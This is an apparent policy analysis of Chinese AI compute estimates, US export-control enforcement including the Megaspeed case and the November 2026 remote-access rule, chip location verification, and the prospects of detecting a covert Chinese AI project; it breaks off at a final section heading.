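DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, about 24 times as many. The first figure is the number of chips used to train one model, and the second is an estimate of all the chips available to the company, so neither refutes the other.

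DeepSeek's figure covers a single training run. The run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, as if it had rented the chips:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

2.788 million chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

These numbers could be correct whether DeepSeek had 2,048 chips or 50,000, because it could have been using any additional chips to run experiments, serve customers or train other models.

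SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, could use 50,000 chips in total, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s making up much of the rest. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, the total would come to about 24,500 H100e. High-Flyer's earlier purchases make a large stock plausible. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that by mid-2022 the fund had over 10,000 A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, more than 30 times the stated cost of training V3.

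Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's low costs encouraged people who thought efficient methods had undermined the chip controls. The $5.6 million figure is evidence that DeepSeek trained one model efficiently. It does not show that a developer can stay near the frontier with few chips, because it leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for experiments and earlier models.

The unnamed US official's claim that DeepSeek trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips doesn't help estimate how many chips DeepSeek has. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell use in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. This makes the official's claim more believable but doesn't prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could generally rent Blackwells abroad legally before the November rule.

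The administration could have strong evidence against DeepSeek and still have chosen not to act, so its response doesn't settle the matter either. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek to its list of companies that need a licence to buy US technology, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

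Uncertainty about DeepSeek's compute hardly affects the national total, since 24,500 H100e is less than 1 percent of 3 million. It has a much larger effect on estimates of how much compute a Chinese developer needs to stay near the frontier.

### How the ratio could change by 2030

In Rhodium Group's two scenarios, the US compute advantage in 2030 ranges from threefold to seventeenfold, depending on whether Chinese firms can rent compute through large American cloud companies (the transactional scenario) or face strict controls, and on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Strict controls would double the advantage in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold.

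Turning the 2030 ratios upside down gives Chinese compute as a share of American compute:

| Policy | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 20% | 33% |
| Strict | 6% | 20% |

Fast growth adds about 14 percentage points under either policy, and so does choosing the transactional policy over the strict one, so American policy and the success of Chinese factories matter about equally in these scenarios. The comparison is approximate because Rhodium rounds its ratios and American compute may differ between scenarios.

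Epoch AI's work on memory makes slow growth look more likely. Even under assumptions Epoch calls optimistic, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch expects it to make about a million in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM, so its output would have to grow more than tenfold in two years.

Both of Rhodium's scenarios depend on Washington stopping smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not yet managed to do. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the administration from committing to either.

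It would also be hard to tell from public estimates whether a strict policy was working. The US advantage in 2027 is about 1.7 times as large in the strict scenario as in the transactional one. But the high estimate of China's compute at the start of 2026 is 2.7 times the low one, so this uncertainty could hide the policy's whole effect.

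## Whether US agencies can trace where AI chips are used

US agencies can usually find out who bought an AI chip and where the seller sent it. They have much more trouble learning whether the chip stayed there, and until November 2026 nobody had to tell them who was renting it. This gap is large because diverted and rented chips make up roughly half of Chinese developers' estimated computing power.

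### From the licence to the server rack

BIS learns most from licence applications, which name the buyer, the chips and the intended use before the chips ship. But for most of the time since 2022, sellers could ship chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, provided the buyer wasn't headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as Chinese demand shifted to nearby countries.

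If a sale needs no licence, the seller has to check the customer. It may not ship chips when it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which under the export rules includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. A seller should ask questions if an unknown company orders thousands of chips and won't say who will use them. But a chip often changes hands several times after the first sale. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which sell to data-centre operators, which rent computing power to customers. Many servers travel from Taiwan to Southeast Asia without entering the United States, so they never appear in American export records.

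BIS can also inspect sites before it grants a licence or after delivery. An officer visits the site, compares the goods with the paperwork and interviews staff. The host government has to agree to the visit, and in China the Ministry of Commerce arranges it. The officer can confirm that a chip is in the right rack on the day of the visit, but can't tell whether it will still be there next month or who is using it remotely from another country.

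BIS has few people to trace where chips are used. It reported about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023, a record at the time, covering everything it controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and CNAS found that only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave BIS $191 million for each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and Congress approved $235 million. The increase is substantial, but new agents take time to hire and train.

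Smugglers exploit the gaps between these checks by buying through companies with no obvious link to China, declaring a false final user, or sending the goods on after delivery. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some AI server shipments they considered high-risk. Trackers can help build a case against a known suspect, but they are not a workable way to monitor the whole AI chip trade.

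### The Megaspeed investigation

BIS used most of these checks on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and has still not shown publicly where all of Megaspeed's chips went. The company began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors. It soon committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's summary of a New York Times investigation.

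In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because the company's purchases looked suspiciously large. Some of the Nvidia hardware was still in boxes, and officials worried that someone would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the investigation, reports that officials suspected other chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said there was no evidence of smuggling. The chips Megaspeed installed in Malaysia and Indonesia seemed to serve customers in China remotely, which many companies then believed was legal.

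In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead on a criminal investigation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). But BIS waited until 23 November 2026, 26 months after the visit to Malaysia, to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive US technology.

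Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen". A general reluctance to use the list seems a more likely reason for the delay than a wish to protect the criminal case. Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Protecting the case became a weak reason to wait once investigators had questioned the chief executive, and weaker still after the New York Times published its findings in October 2025. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. Better tracing would have helped, but BIS already had enough information to act much sooner.

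Commerce acted only after the case became a public scandal. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports of a personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the listing. Beijing calls the spying accusation groundless, the attorney general said the Justice Department had not confirmed it, and Reuters could not verify it. Even if the accusation were true, it would not show where Megaspeed's chips are.

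In early December, Reuters published details from 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that BIS put on the Entity List along with Megaspeed. Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, which carries the Reuters report, describes a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

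The order works out at about $3.5 million per system, which fits a rack of 72 Blackwell chips much better than an ordinary eight-chip server. If the systems are such racks, the 440 of them would contain almost 32,000 chips, with the computing power of about 72,000 H100s. That is around three times the computing power SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had in early 2025. The order was worth more than six times BIS's annual budget.

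But the documents are approvals and don't prove that anyone delivered the systems. The deposit and the order both amend an existing agreement, so they may partly cover the same hardware. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* stresses that the records don't identify the final users or show that Chinese companies used the chips remotely or that any hardware reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips. The records are strong evidence that Megaspeed meant to supply Alibaba's subsidiary with a huge amount of computing power, but much weaker evidence of smuggling.

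This distinction also affects national estimates, because Megaspeed is one of the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's count of chips that reportedly left legal supply chains. If most of Megaspeed's chips are still running in Malaysia, they should be counted with the rented chips.

BIS didn't need proof of smuggling to blacklist Megaspeed. Its filing cites a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, complained that BIS had left out a footnote that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesman replies in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever it was made. He appears to be right, since a separate rule already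 covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The missing footnote matters more for weaker chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The same threshold applies to computing power provided to companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

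The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, since each has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without a licence, but fewer of the newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough to reach the limit, or five racks' worth. Megaspeed seems to have ordered hundreds of racks of that size.

With 757 chips instead of 2,048, DeepSeek's 57-day training run for V3 would have taken about five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 while staying below the limit. But V3 dates from 2024, and a developer trying to catch up with today's best models would need far more chips.

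An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers" that share their work and resources. It doesn't add up chips in unlinked ones, so a Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from unrelated operators. Those chips would be of some use for experiments or for serving users, but not for one large training run. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States.

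Sellers must now obtain a data centre's checks on the companies that rent from it, including who owns or controls those companies. If the centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule even covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese one. A data centre that begins serving Chinese companies above the limit will need authorisation then, even if it bought its chips years earlier.

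The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients headquartered in the US or with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

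Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, under the rule, they may "face future export restrictions".

### What the government will learn

The rule should give BIS several kinds of information it mostly lacked. The National Law Review (2026) lists the contents of the monthly reports, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the filings for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people.

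| Source | What BIS can learn | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications for the five countries | The buyer, the chips and their planned use | Changes after delivery |
| Monthly reports on American recipients there | The companies involved and their parents, the chip model, number and destination | Who rents the chips |
| Applications from data centres with Chinese customers | The customers and the computing power they use | Operators that don't apply |
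| Sellers' records of customer checks | The owners of a data centre's customers, if BIS asks | False answers from the data centre |
| Filings on recommender systems | The customer and the computing power it uses | Other work on the same chips |

The shipment records will be an improvement because they should cover servers that never pass through an American port. But the monthly reports concern American companies, which are probably the least likely to divert chips. For everyone else, BIS will depend on what applicants tell it and on sellers' records that it sees only when it asks for them. The rule doesn't require anyone to report regularly on how the chips are used.

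The exception for recommender systems will be hard to police. Alibaba and ByteDance both need a lot of computing power to recommend products and videos, and the same chips can train a language model. A company that rents out whole machines may not be able to tell which of the two a customer is doing. Katten also notes that BIS's text contradicts itself, because it exempts recommender systems in one place but elsewhere gives their operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

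Host governments may supply data that helps check where chips are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 servers, just over the rule's limit, need roughly a megawatt before cooling. If a site has imported thousands of chips but uses only enough power for a few hundred, the rest are probably still in boxes or somewhere else. Inspectors could have used this comparison at Megaspeed.

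The rule may also leave Washington knowing less about Chinese developers who respond by moving to machines that no American company supplies or monitors.

### Checking a chip's location by its reply time

None of these records would alert BIS if someone moved a chip last week. Location verification might. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described one version in 2024. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

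maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore and the chip is just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where it is meant to be, the reply should take only a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't seem nearer than it is. This holds only while the key stays secret, because another device in Johor could otherwise use it to answer in the chip's place.

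In practice the method is less precise than the formula suggests, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. With servers nearby, it can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it's in. It works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip known to be within 300 kilometres of Hanoi could be in China.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, broken, or switched off, so a single missing response is weak evidence of smuggling. If thousands of chips from the same buyer failed to respond, that would be a good reason to send an inspector. A chip that responds from Johor may still be running work for a customer in Beijing. Location verification could therefore help against smuggling but not against renting, so it can't replace the customer checks in the November rule.

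In July 2025, the White House's AI plan recommended exploring location verification. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require it for controlled chips within six months of becoming law and would require sellers to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion. Gulf News reports that by late November 2026 lawmakers were preparing to attach bipartisan export-control bills to the year-end defence bill. That could give location verification a way to become law.

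Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong objection to remote kill switches but a weaker one to signed replies, which don't have to give anyone control of the chip. Any compulsory feature, though, adds something that hackers could attack. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that uses reply times and that customers can choose to install. The method therefore seems feasible, but a smuggler has no reason to install optional software.

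Beijing also objects to tracking. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Compulsory tracking could reduce Nvidia's licensed sales in China, which would weaken Huang's case for keeping Chinese developers on American chips. Beijing's objections should be a smaller obstacle in Malaysia or Singapore, where it has no say over which chips a data centre buys.

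### The legal doubt and the first year

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. It isn't clear that renting out a computer counts as an export or transfer. BIS used to advise that it didn't, because the provider doesn't send the customer anything that the rules control. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access and that Congress hasn't passed. That support suggests BIS didn't already have this authority.

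The rule partly avoids the problem by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips. This looks most defensible for new sales, since BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. It is more doubtful when the owner of chips exported legally years ago merely takes on a new customer.

BIS also claims that its October 2023 rule already covered some renting. By its reading, sellers have needed a licence since then if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS states in the new rule's preamble that the older control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

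That claim could also reduce the information BIS receives. BIS invites companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, but Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer first. A data centre operator that applies for a licence before the February deadline also has to reveal that it serves Chinese customers, and BIS may regard its past business as illegal. Some operators will probably drop those customers or say nothing. BIS would learn more if it promised not to punish operators for past arrangements they disclose by the deadline.

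A court may take some time to settle the question, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's rules from most ordinary legal challenges. A company might have to wait until BIS penalises it before it can challenge a rule in court. Congress could remove most of the doubt sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

The applications that arrive by 17 February will be the first evidence of whether the rule works. A large number would give BIS its first reasonably full list of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. If few arrive, operators may have dropped their Chinese customers or may be hiding them. Outside counts of Chinese tenants in Johor and Batam, like those Epoch AI publishes, could help show which by the autumn of 2027.

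The price of Nvidia servers on China's unofficial market is another useful sign, because it should rise if Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and can't replace them. If rented computing and the price both fall, chips are probably reaching China some other way, unless Beijing has started letting in many more H200s.

The best evidence that BIS can trace chips would be a case that it opens from the new records, without first needing a newspaper report, and brings to a decision in much less than 26 months.

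## Whether China could hide a large AI project

Public estimates of the computing power available to Chinese developers are uncertain by more than a million H100s, so a secret project with 200,000 could be missing from the totals without anyone noticing.

Whether someone would find it another way depends on what China was hiding. The government could build a secret data centre or run a secret project inside a known one. A known company could also finish a powerful model and keep it to itself. Detection gets harder in that order. A large data centre has to draw power and get rid of heat, but the work inside it leaves few signs outdoors, and a finished model is just a file.

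### Signs of a secret data centre

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis gives a sense of scale. In early 2025 it had 200,000 Nvidia chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW), according to Pilz and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a similar ratio, about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. A secret site as large as Colossus would need high-voltage lines or its own power station.

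Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists rows of backup generators and a substation, which, along with the cooling units, distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time.

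Construction is also hard to conceal. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* summarises an Al Jazeera investigation and describes satellite images of a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The site was farmland and a small village in July 2025. About 15 months later, the developer had handed over a first phase with roughly 200 MW of power.

Buying the chips would also leave evidence, and hiring the staff might too. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. A Chinese project might similarly lead well-known researchers to leave their jobs and stop publishing. But Beijing already discourages some AI researchers from travelling, so a researcher's absence from conferences now has a more ordinary explanation.

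A government could disguise some of these signs. It could put the computers underground and use river water to carry away the heat, or put them next to an aluminium smelter, which may itself use several hundred megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that operators can keep some cooling equipment indoors and lay power cables underground. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, but Epoch says one can hold tens of thousands of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding data centres on the seabed, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect.

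China's nuclear forces offer a precedent. Good Authority recounts how private organisations used commercial satellite images to reveal Chinese missile sites that Beijing may not have wanted to disclose. In May 2026, Reuters' *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* described more than 80 launch pads, along with bunkers and two large bases that China had built over six years. Researchers had already documented the bases, but nobody had reported the scale of the construction, and analysts still had to infer what some of the buildings were for. Outsiders would probably also find a large secret data centre eventually, though perhaps not quickly, and they might not recognise what it was.

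### What analysts have found from satellite images

The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), written for Epoch AI. Huawei's Horinger campus, also in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. In the other two they found four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computers.

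Satellite images also showed which buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. By August 2026, three buildings were operating, with 170 MW between them.

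The images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of what Huawei had sold four months before each building opened. Their central estimate is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, even though Huawei isn't hiding the site. This supports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 warning that analysts can't easily determine the number or type of chips from satellite images.

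After a broad search of China's main data-centre hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one of them has 123,000 H100e. A secret site with 200,000 H100e would therefore be larger than any of these three known sites.

The search has big gaps, though. Epoch estimates that its database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 78 percent), but its coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps an earlier version of the data, counts three Chinese sites out of 86. Horinger, the VNET campus and a 32,000-H100e site described in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) add up to 236,000 H100e. Even with 100,000 more for Huawei's campus at Wuhu, the total is less than a fifth of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's April estimates put inside China.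 Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has measured yet, but having so many unexamined sites would make a secret one easier to overlook.

Epoch also learns about most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases before it studies the images, and a secret data centre would not be announced. But some projects that one might expect to be secret leave a public trail. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes how local authorities in western China authorised projects that relied on banned chips, though authorisation doesn't prove that the chips ever arrived.

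US intelligence agencies can search more widely than Epoch, with better satellites and without waiting for public announcements. The public doesn't know how well they search, so Epoch's failure to find a secret data centre is weak evidence that the agencies would fail too.

### Secret work in a known data centre

An outsider can know where a data centre is without knowing who is using it. Epoch can describe the VNET campus building by building, but marks both the owner and the user of its chips as "speculative". It thinks ByteDance might be both.

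TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train models on them. An analyst with satellite images might confirm that the buildings exist, but couldn't tell whether DeepSeek later used the chips to train models, for itself or for the military.

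*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and undeclared use of known ones as separate problems. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever method is less likely to be caught, so the weaker check determines the overall chance of detection. If inspectors would find 90 percent of hidden data centres but only 30 percent of undeclared projects in known ones, a government that knew these odds would use a known data centre and face a 30 percent risk of being caught.

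Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. The chips could keep records of their own work, devices on the cables could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could check whether power use matches the work an operator has declared. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Satellite images have only a supporting role in their proposal.

They think states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical checks until researchers improve them. They call the effectiveness of the three methods that rely on people "unclear". Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

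The better checks also need China's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access the suspected country has to give. Satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data need little or none, while inspections need the country's consent. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because inspectors inside a data centre can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet, but the United States has no right to inspect Chinese data centres. For now, Washington can rely on only one of Baker and colleagues' six layers, its own intelligence.

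### An unreleased model

A company can keep a model to itself by training it as it trained the last one and then not releasing it. This requires no new building or extra chips. American developers also hold models back, so this isn't necessarily a sign of a state project. Outsiders would have to learn about the model from staff, intercepted messages or attacks that seemed beyond the abilities of any known model.

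Checks on large-scale computing don't help much once a model has been trained. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips working for months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale. A few hundred chips would be enough for some kinds of hacking.

Chinese developers have usually released their models quickly, which makes a large store of hidden ones less likely today. That could change if Beijing began to screen models for hacking ability before release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines such a system in one scenario. Officials would see every strong model before its release and could ask a company to keep one back for government use, so the government could have a hidden model without building a covert project.

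### What finding nothing proves

A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of a secret project, and should lower it more if the search would probably have detected one. Nobody knows the real detection rates, because nobody knows how many projects have stayed hidden. The percentages here are assumptions that illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose an analyst starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project. If d is the chance that the search would find an existing project, and the search never raises a false alarm, then:

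probability after finding nothing = 0.20 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.20 × (1 − d) + 0.80]

With an 80 percent chance of detection, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5 percent. With a 30 percent chance, it is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15 percent. The table also includes a much weaker search and an analyst who was more suspicious from the start.

| Chance of detection | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
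| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |

If the agencies search carefully, they might have an 80 percent chance of detecting a secret data centre as large as Colossus. The chance seems more like 30 percent for secret work in a known data centre, and perhaps 10 percent for an unreleased model. An official could therefore rightly dismiss the idea of a huge secret data centre and still know almost nothing about unreleased models.

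Repeating a search doesn't help much if it misses the same things each time. For example, ten years of photographs of a building won't show what a customer is running inside it.

The public can infer even less from Washington's silence, because the agencies might find a project and not announce it. If they had an 80 percent chance of finding a project but announced only half of what they found, the public would have a 40 percent chance of hearing about it. Silence should then lower the 20 percent estimate only to 13 percent.

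### Evidence on a secret state programme

No public evidence establishes that the Chinese government is running a secret programme to build frontier models. The evidence is stronger that the government directs parts of the AI industry and could keep a large technical project secret.

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a "state-directed campaign" to build data centres, which it links to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. But the campaign is public, with a stated national target for computing power. The report supports the claim that the state is involved but provides little evidence about whether anything is hidden.

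China's chip programme is better evidence that the country can keep projects secret. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine early that year, with some of its engineers working under false names. The public didn't hear about the machine for months, even though it filled most of a factory floor. But it didn't need hundreds of megawatts, so it would have been much easier to hide than a data centre the size of Colossus.

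The Chinese military and security services use AI from private companies. An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and related organisations. Anthropic says the Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen the military. Neither source describes a state laboratory training its own frontier model. If anything, a military that can download a strong model from DeepSeek has less reason to build its own. But close ties between companies and the security services would make it easier for the state to use a company's unreleased model.

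The behaviour of Chinese hackers is some evidence against a secret programme. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Because the hackers used an American model, Anthropic was able to watch and then stop them. They would have had less reason to take that risk if they had a better Chinese model. This evidence is only moderate, because the hackers may not have had access to a secret model, and it is now a year old. The shortage of chips and Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s also count against a secret programme.

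Some of the most dramatic claims of a hidden AI project rest on secrecy alone. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a 1,500-acre military complex southwest of Beijing could hide a data centre, because it is huge, heavily guarded and partly underground. The same features would fit a wartime command centre. US officials think the complex is one, according to Next Wave Wire's *Beijing's Vast New 'Military City' Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2026), which relays the Financial Times' reporting.

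Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that China would build such a complex if it had a secret AI programme, and an 80 percent chance if it didn't. An analyst who had put the chance of a secret programme at 20 percent should then raise it to only 22 percent after seeing the complex. Large cooling towers and a new substation would be much better evidence.

Alex Stamos's suggestion about unreleased Chinese models and Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" belong in the same category. Neither man produced public evidence. Secrecy is more informative when it is new, as it was when the physicists stopped publishing in 1942. The Chinese military has always been secretive about its bases, so its secrecy about them is weaker evidence of a hidden AI project.

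### What could make hiding easier

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If they could spread training over many sites, a government could hide the work in small data centres. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that groups of chips could train separately for about 500 steps between exchanges, though they tested this on small models. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that China activated in December 2025 to link computing centres in 40 cities, supposedly with 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a data-centre contractor, and the figure doesn't come from an independent test or show that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network.

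If China split 200,000 H100s among 20 sites, each would need only about 15 MW, and Epoch is worried about missing sites under 100 MW. But more sites give investigators more chances to find one. If they had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. A site they found would look like any other small data centre, though, and they would still have to work out what it was for.

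More efficient algorithms would make a project easier to hide too. If Amodei is right that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, a project that needs 300 MW today would need 75 MW next year and about 19 MW the year after. A secret project could therefore match today's best models fairly soon without a conspicuous data centre. Overtaking the best models of the time would be much harder, because known companies also benefit from better algorithms and would have far more chips.

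Chinese-made chips would leave no American sales records, but they use more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by compute, needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e, based on Epoch AI's figures of 946 MW and 1.1 million H100e. A secret project with 200,000 H100e would therefore draw about 420 MW using Huawei chips like Horinger's, compared with about 170 MW using chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2.

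It would also take nearly a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and companies waiting for those chips might notice. This obstacle will shrink as Huawei's output grows. But Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggled Blackwells would be easier to hide from satellites and wouldn't take chips from Huawei's customers, though American investigators would have some chance of tracing them.

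## Whether uncertainty makes the United States and China race faster

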